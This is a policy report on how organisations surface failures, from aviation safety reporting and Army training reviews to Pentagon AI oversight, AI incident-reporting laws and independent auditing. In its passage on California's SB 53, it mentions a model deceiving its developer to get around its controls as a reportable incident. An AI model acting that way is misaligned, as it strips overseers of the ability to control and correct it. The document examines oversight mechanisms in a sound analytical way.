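Justice John Paul Stevens answered this objection in a footnote to the 1984 decision, which the U.S. Department of Justice later highlighted. He argued that secrecy does not necessarily leave the public with less information, because the government would not have obtained the statements without promising to keep them secret. That reasoning holds only for witnesses who would otherwise have stayed silent. Suppose ten witnesses speak frankly under the promise, and six would have done so without it. Investigators gain four statements, but the public loses access to six that it might otherwise have read.

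Nobody has established how much the promise to witnesses improves candour or safety. In *Machin*, the inspector general credited the safety programme with much of the continuing fall in the Air Force's accident rate. The programme may well deserve some credit, but better aircraft and training could also have lowered the rate, and the Air Force was defending its secrecy at the time. The argument that the promise makes witnesses more candid is convincing and fits the Danish evidence, but there are no counts of frank statements from before and after the promise was made.

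### Reviews that start from a recording

The US Army's combat training centres take almost the opposite approach, making failures so visible that hiding them would be pointless. At a centre such as the National Training Center, in the Californian desert, a brigade fights a mock battle against a resident force that knows the ground. Lasers on weapons and vehicles register the hits. The Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018) calls for an outside observer to accompany each platoon and for others to watch the battalion and brigade staffs around the clock. The centres also record data on how each unit performed.

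After each phase, an observer leads an after-action review. The U.S. Army Combined Arms Center's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* has the review's leader begin with what the unit had planned to do and then guide a discussion of what it did. The soldiers work out for themselves why the two differed and what they should change. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* explains that they need help because it is hard to see how one soldier's actions affected the outcome of a large exercise. A company commander may sincerely remember holding a ridge until noon, while the recording shows that the company had lost most of its vehicles by ten.

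These reviews use recordings, so they don't depend on anyone volunteering a mistake. A commander whose mistake is already on the screen has little to lose by admitting it and may even look better for explaining it. By contrast, units usually evaluate themselves when they train at their home bases. GAO found that this training generally lacked realism and that evaluators used ambiguous criteria.

The Army does not keep the results private. Under its rules, commanders are to consider them when assessing their unit's readiness, and a more senior officer uses them to help decide whether the unit can move on to a harder mission. Leaders also receive assessments of their leadership. Under the rules, retraining on a task "is not an indication of failure", which gives some protection to a commander who asks to try again. But a former battalion executive officer, writing in Field Grade Leader's *Organizational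 Goals for NTC*, describes the centres as a place where mid-ranking officers "either get results or get exposed".

The National Training Center has also begun to keep units there until they reach a 90% operational readiness rating, according to Army Times' *Brigade commanders face tougher tests during combat training rotations*. The rule should get vehicles repaired, but it also gives tired soldiers a strong reason to count a doubtful vehicle as ready. Outside observers are better placed to catch this than anyone at home would be. It remains unclear whether a poor performance at a centre harms an officer's career, or whether the fear of that makes the reviews less frank.

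The evidence is better on what happens after units return home. GAO surveyed battalions that had trained at the centres in fiscal 1998, and 96 responded. In the 90 days after the exercise, 95% had lost a significant number of key people, and 76% of the commanders said they had been unable to work on all the weaknesses the exercise revealed. Yet 54 of the 96 battalions reported the same readiness as before or better, overall and for both personnel and training.

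Of the 96 battalions, 54 reported steady or better readiness, and about 73 had commanders who had not been able to work on every weakness. At least 54 + 73 − 96 = 31 battalions therefore reported steady or better readiness despite unfinished work on known problems. Some of those 31 ratings may still have been accurate, because a battalion can lose its operations officer and stay in the same rating band, and some of the weaknesses may have been minor. But the overlap shows that an independent check can find a problem without changing the self-assessment that superiors read. The Army had an outsider's evidence on each battalion but let the commander decide how much of it to include in the rating.

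The checks had also become easier. Many units arrived poorly prepared, so the centres restricted the opposing force's use of mines, artillery, chemical weapons and certain tactics. This may have been sensible teaching, since a battalion that loses in the first hour doesn't learn much. But a battalion that did well in 1998 would not necessarily have done well under the full conditions.

### Counting failures beside speed

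Software teams face pressures much more like those of an adoption-speed scorecard. Many of them use measures from DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and release software. Deployment frequency is how often a team releases changes, and lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach users. Change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a problem needing urgent repair, and recovery time is how long the team takes to fix it. DORA pairs the two measures of speed with the two measures of failure, so a team can't look good on speed alone.

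This illustrative example shows how much difference that can make:

| Team | Releases in a month | Failed releases | Change failure rate | Average recovery time | Total time in failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 5% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| B | 80 | 16 | 20% | 6 hours | 96 hours |

A scorecard that counted only releases would rank Team B first. With all four measures, a manager would see that Team B releases twice as often as Team A but leaves its users with a broken product for 48 times as long.

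DORA's 2024 survey found that teams that used more AI tended to deliver software more slowly and less reliably. In its 2025 survey, greater AI use went with faster but still less stable delivery. A company that measured only speed would have seen the 2025 result as a success and missed the instability. The surveys can't establish that AI caused the instability, because teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in other ways.

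The measures do not protect people who report failures, and they are largely self-reported. DORA's survey asks people in the industry to estimate their own teams' performance. Inside a company, the team often decides what counts as a failure, so it could lower its change failure rate by describing urgent repairs as planned improvements. Logs of outages and withdrawn releases would make this harder, but someone outside the team would have to read them.

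The DORA measures are a good correction to a scorecard that ignores failures, but there is no strong reason to think they make people more honest. They may even give teams a new temptation not to report failures, since reporting one now lowers their own score.

### What the protections cover

| Structure | Who receives the report | What protects the reporter | What is not protected | Evidence of greater candour |
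|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives many penalties | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | Wide use for 50 years, but under-reporting unknown |
| Danish law | The aviation authority and safety investigators | Immunity and legally enforced secrecy | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse, late reports | Reported losses of separation roughly tripled |
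| Military safety investigation | The safety board | A promise of confidentiality that courts uphold | Facts, names, statements to anyone else | Plausible, but no counts |
| Training centre review | The unit and its superiors | Very little | Almost everything | Failures become visible, but ratings may not change |
| DORA measures | The team and its managers | Nothing in the measures themselves | Everything | Little or none |

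Protected reporting works best for failures that only the reporter knows about. A recording can show that a pilot crossed a runway, but only the pilot can explain that two signs looked alike in the rain. Independent checks work best when a failure leaves a trace, such as a hit on a tank at a training centre. The best evidence of greater candour comes from Denmark's law, which combines elements of both. It makes reporting less risky, and because pilots also have a duty to report, a controller who stays silent is more likely to be caught.

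These protections might not transfer easily to a team on an adoption-speed scorecard. They shield a person from fines, suspension or discipline. But the leader of an AI project may worry more about a delayed release, a lower rank or a smaller budget, and immunity from discipline doesn't prevent any of those. A waiver for the project would also have to protect its score, for instance by not counting the days the team spends repairing a fault it reported.

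Anonymity is also much easier to achieve in a large population. Any of thousands of American pilots could have made a wrong turn described in NASA's database. Each of the Pentagon's Pace-Setting Projects has a single accountable leader, so even an unsigned report of a fault in Swarm Forge, one of those projects, identifies its leader. Removing the project's name as well would protect the leader, but nobody would then know which tool to fix. Operators who use GenAI.mil are easier to keep anonymous because there are over a million of them.

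### When nobody acts on the reports

NASA can pass on a warning but can't make anyone respond to it. Sometimes a response comes quickly. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would repaint and enlarge the "X" on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway's edge. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The small number of alerts isn't in itself a sign of neglect, since many reports describe minor or familiar errors, or events that others have also reported.

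The number of analysts has been a more serious limit. When Linda Connell of NASA directed the system, she told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. Staff read every report, but they contacted the reporter, wrote a summary and added it to the public database for only about 20% of them. That share may have changed in the years since.

The system is still cheap. NASA estimates that processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 reports it expects. At half an hour per report, people spend about 63,000 hours a year writing them. By NASA's estimates of hourly pay, that time is worth slightly more than the processing costs. Privacy does limit follow-up, because once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, an analyst who notices a pattern two years later cannot call the pilot to ask another question.

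The training centres have wasted far more. In 1999 the Army was spending about $1 billion a year on them, but GAO found that it could not combine the centres' data to see whether its units were improving, because each centre's contractor used its own software. About 90% of the electronic data never reached the office responsible for drawing lessons from it, and the office couldn't have read the data anyway. The Army decided not to fund a plan to fix this, which would have cost around $2 million. GAO had examined the same problem in 1986, when it reviewed the National Training Center's recording system, which had cost more than $42 million to maintain and operate.

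The Army's own review in 1998 found that units at the National Training Center had been making many of the same mistakes since 1994. For example, they still failed to coordinate artillery with advancing troops, and wounded soldiers waited too long for treatment. The observers had presumably pointed these mistakes out many times. Each unit received a take-home package of its results, but 30% of the commanders in GAO's survey thought it was of little or no use. One package took three months to arrive, by which time many of the officers it described would have moved to other jobs.

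Reporters notice when their reports lead to nothing. Naviair gives its controllers feedback when a report arrives and again when the analysis is finished. It also briefs them in groups twice a year, with replays of radar recordings where possible. It concluded that without useful feedback, controllers would come to see the system as a "paper-pushing" exercise. Even a controller with full immunity has to spend time on each report, and may stop writing them if the last five got no response.

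## Who can check reports on deployed AI today?

A monthly report on a Pentagon AI project goes first to the CDAO, whose job is both to spread AI quickly and to make sure people use it responsibly. Congress's auditors and the Pentagon's testing office can check the project from outside the CDAO, but the audits take years and the testing office has lost most of its staff. Other groups check private AI companies, including state regulators and auditors the companies hire.

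### The office with two jobs

The CDAO is mainly responsible for developing and deploying AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. It also oversees Responsible AI, the Pentagon's effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division had the task of "accelerating AI adoption by building trust" through testing and monitoring, and of streamlining policy barriers.

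The CDAO's two jobs, testing AI and speeding its adoption, can support each other. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI argues that people adopt tools sooner when they trust them, and good testing can earn that trust. But the jobs conflict when a test finds a fault just before a release, because the CDAO's reputation depends partly on how fast its projects move.

Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, who also receives the monthly speed measures. A tester in the division who wanted to delay a release would have to persuade the head of the CDAO and then perhaps Michael, both of whom are accountable for the projects' pace. The deputy secretary could overrule them, but would not be able to tell from the monthly measures that anything was wrong.

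The Pentagon also lacks a full list of the AI uses it would have to check. CDAO officials counted 378 reported uses in February 2026 but thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

### Three people and a lapsed council

A 2023 memo gave the Responsible AI Division ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, or one for every 126 reported uses. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The division mostly writes guidance for the military services and agencies to carry out, so it never had to inspect every tool. Still, three people can't do much to check whether the services' reports about themselves are true.

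The services and agencies have a council for working through such problems together, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was setting up its own oversight and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet, and GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

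The 2022 plan set out 64 pieces of work, and 35 of them (54.7%) were complete in April 2026, according to the CDAO's records. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's targets of 56% by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. The Pentagon was therefore still short of its September 2024 target.

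GAO found that the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working, so Congress would have learned little from even a perfect completion rate. A published memo and a monitoring system that catches bad answers would each count as one finished task.

### Ten answers from the services

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one AI use. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

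| What GAO asked about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Do its requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said that none did |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine of ten |
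| Does guidance set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven of ten |

The three who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying for failure reports, because people cannot report wrong answers they have not looked at. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have had harmless tools, but target recognition and AI agents are not obviously harmless. Setting up an oversight body on paper is also easier than getting it to act, which may be why the fourth row of the table looks better than the fifth.

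These answers were also self-assessments. GAO says the sample cannot represent the whole department, and its ten uses are under 3% of those reported. But the respondents were answering to an auditor with no say over their budgets or promotions, and they admitted a good deal that made them look bad.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's memorandum, so the adoption-speed scorecard can't have caused the gaps. If GAO asked the same ten offices the same questions in 2027, it could use these answers as a baseline for a small before-and-after comparison, though other changes in the department would make the scorecard's effect harder to isolate.

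A project leader who honestly reports a failure might still be unable to explain it. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that an Air Force respondent said commercial suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and workings.

GAO is independent of the Pentagon, but it is slow. This audit took from September 2024 to October 2026, long enough for a project following the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models to replace its model many times. GAO also can't order changes. It recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the division's staffing. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations in an email that set no completion date.

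The Pentagon's inspector general provides another outside check. It evaluated how the CDAO governs and buys AI, made two recommendations to the office, and closed one after verifying that the office had acted on it. Verifying that a problem was fixed is more useful than accepting a promise to fix it, but the verification still comes long after the problem occurs.

### The tester with a direct line to Congress

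The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has much stronger legal protection than anyone in the CDAO. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the director and staff are independent of the research and engineering chief. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must explain any dismissal to both houses of Congress. The director can see any Pentagon record needed for the job and can send observers to operational tests, which are field trials under realistic combat conditions.

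Every year the director must send a report to Congress and the secretary at the same time, so the secretary cannot soften it before Congress sees it. The report must assess any testing requirements that officials waived. Congress should therefore learn if the Barrier Removal Board waives an operational test for an AI-enabled weapon. The director can also designate a programme as major under this law, which could bring a large AI project under scrutiny. An office chatbot fits less easily, because the law defines operational testing in terms of weapons, equipment and munitions.

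These powers need people. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said that an internal review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). A letter of August 2026 from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which draws on GAO's findings, gives the scale of the change:

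| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The office dropped a third of its programmes, yet the load on each remaining civilian nearly tripled. The civilian count includes administrative staff, so the load on each expert is heavier still. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the officers who follow individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more of them, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Those officers have an interest in a bigger office, though the figures support them. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the cuts halted an outside institute's contract to manage it.

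They also worried that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, to escape some testing. In February 2026, DOT&E had 15 of roughly 110 such efforts on its list. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these efforts. This matters for AI because new technology often enters the force as a prototype.

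In a separate letter, Senator Warren cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system. That would be a striking example of command pressure on a checker, but Warren is a political opponent of Hegseth who relied on news stories, and Hegseth's memo gives efficiency as the reason.

Amy Henninger became director on 23 March 2026, according to her DOT&E biography. By June the office was analysing its workload for Congress. Her predecessor, Carroll Quade, performed the duties without a permanent appointment. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), he promised to support faster fielding and to keep providing "factual ground truth". He wanted testers to join projects earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. That could reduce the conflict between speed and testing, provided that testers remain willing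 to criticise a project team after working beside it for months. The report is dated March, although the legal deadline is 31 January.

Defense News reported that the Pentagon had taken the office's annual reports off its public website by 31 July. An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them. The concern is reasonable in principle, but many of the reports had been public for years. The Project On Government Oversight found that anyone with the addresses could still reach the files on 17 August, and republished them. The statute on the director requires an unclassified report to Congress and does not mention a website, so members should still receive it.

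### What AI companies must report

Three laws require AI companies to report serious failures to a government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
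|---|---|---|---|
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to infrastructure |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State, which is creating an oversight office in its financial regulator | The market surveillance authority of the country concerned |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 days after learning of it |
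| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | None | 10 days for a death, two for widespread harm or disrupted infrastructure |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
| Protection for staff | For employees who handle serious safety risks | State employment law, with no special clause | The EU's whistleblower directive |

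In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, in many cases until as late as December 2027. Article 73 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it would cover few systems if that classification were delayed.

New York's deadline, which looks the strictest, runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could investigate for three weeks before making that determination, report within two days, and still meet it. The same company would miss California's deadline, which runs from discovery, if it had discovered the incident at the start. Regulators will need to see internal messages to know when either period began.

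California also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Its definition includes deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises a catastrophic risk. Amazon's 13-hour outage and a chatbot's invented supply figures would almost certainly not qualify. The false intelligence about the Chinese ship might well not qualify either, since officials stopped the operation in time. The EU's law exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

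So the laws may catch disasters but miss the ordinary failures that could have warned of them. The bar is high for good reason, since an agency that received every chatbot's wrong answers could read almost none of them. But it also means a company can obey SB 53 fully and still have no reliable count of its own failures.

SB 53 should make staying silent about an incident riskier, because members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer. The fine alone might not outweigh the cost of delaying a release, though the publicity could.

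The Californian law protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the reporter every month. These updates might prevent the discouragement that Danish controllers would have felt without feedback. An engineer on an ordinary product team may not be protected, even if they saw the failure first.

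### Auditors that the companies hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary and follows an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

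If the companies hire the auditors, they presumably choose and pay them too. An auditor who writes a harsh report might lose next year's contract, much as a mentor in Afghanistan could make a tour look unsuccessful by giving low grades. Paid auditors can still be useful, because they have reputations to protect and may find faults that a company missed. Longer contracts that a client can't cancel after bad news would help, and so would letting a public body pick the auditor from a list.

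Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. Until then, each company and its auditor may have to decide together what counts as a good result. It will also matter whether auditors can draw their own samples from a company's logs or must rely on documents the company selects.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

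The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

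The public accounts don't show who is right. A company has to protect some information, including details that could help attackers, and a researcher with good intentions can still break a rule that protects it. But an outside evaluator often depends on employees to explain what a test result means or which question to ask next. If employees can't tell which conversations are allowed, the careful ones may say less to the evaluator, even if the company dismissed their colleagues for a legitimate reason.

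SB 53 protects disclosures only to listed recipients, and private evaluators aren't among them, so the law alone would not protect someone for telling METR about a danger. Other employment laws might, depending on what the person disclosed. A company could remove much of the doubt by making a written agreement with its evaluator beforehand about what staff may share and whom they should ask about hard cases. Neither account links the dismissals to an adoption target, so the dismissals are evidence about the risks of talking to a checker, not about scorecards.

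### One monthly report, redesigned

The Pentagon could improve its own reports without waiting for a new law. Suppose an AI tool that helps units order supplies handles 200,000 requests in a month. The team's leader now reports that number and the 24 days it took to deploy a new model. This example is imaginary, and the figures and estimates of effort below are illustrative.

| Entry | This month | Who verifies it | Cost in speed |
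|---|---|---|---|
| Days from a model's release to deployment | 24 | Anyone, from the vendor's release date | None |
| Failures per 1,000 uses | 20 | Outside reviewers, from a random sample of logs | About 83 hours of review, after release |
| Noticed failures reported within 72 hours | 80% | The same reviewers, from messages and confidential interviews | Ten minutes per report, plus the interviews |
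| Checks waived, and the safeguards that replaced them | One waived, none replaced | DOT&E or a service's test agency | An hour to record, or days if a new safeguard must come first |
| Days paused to repair a reported fault | 6 | Reviewers, from the dates of the fault report and the repair | Six days, which don't count against the team's score |

The failure rate must come from the sample, not from the team's own reports. Otherwise a team could improve its score by reporting less, as it can with the DORA measures. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random outputs against warehouse records and find 20 wrong. The estimated failure rate is 2% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1% to 2.9%), or about 4,000 failures among the month's 200,000 requests. If users sent in 400 failure reports, each about a different failure, around 90% of failures went unreported.

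At five minutes per output, the review takes 83 hours. It happens after release, so it needn't delay anything. Checking an intelligence summary might take an hour, so reviewers could check 200 a month and combine five months of results. They wouldn't need to know how a supplier's model works, which avoids part of the problem the Air Force complained about, but they would need clearances and access to classified systems.

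The third entry also needs care, because a team can look more candid by leaving failures unreported. Suppose staff notice ten failures, report eight after two days and the other two after 30 days. The average delay is 7.6 days. If they never report the last two, the average falls to two days. The share of all noticed failures that staff report within 72 hours avoids this problem, because it is 80% in both cases. The clock should start at the first message or log entry that mentions the fault, because a team that picks its own date of discovery can always appear prompt.

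A sample will usually miss rare dangers. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The Pentagon would still depend on users and engineers to report such answers, so it should let them report to someone outside the project and should not deduct points when they do.

Only the last two entries can slow a project much. A replacement safeguard might add several days to a release, and a repair has no fixed time limit. Because repair days don't count against the score, teams may be tempted to describe any delay as a repair. Reviewers should therefore confirm that the fault report came before the pause.

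Reviewing all seven Pace-Setting Projects would take about 583 hours a month, or four full-time people. Reviewing all 378 reported uses would take nearly 200 people, which is unrealistic. But ten or eleven people could review 20 uses chosen at random each month. Each use would have a 48% chance of at least one review within a year, and its leader would not know in advance when a review was coming.

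The CDAO's Responsible AI Division would be about that size if fully staffed, but the reviewers should not work for the CDAO. DOT&E has the independence and legal access to records, though it would need the extra posts and perhaps a clearer mandate for software that isn't part of a weapon. The reviewers could send their figures to the project leader, the deputy secretary and Michael on the same day, and keep the original in case someone later edits it. The project leader could add a comment but not change the numbers.

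Someone would also have to collect the lessons from the reviews. GAO found that officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to gather lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. If reviewers find that a supplier's model produces part numbers that don't exist, the next office to buy that model should be able to read about the problem before signing the contract.
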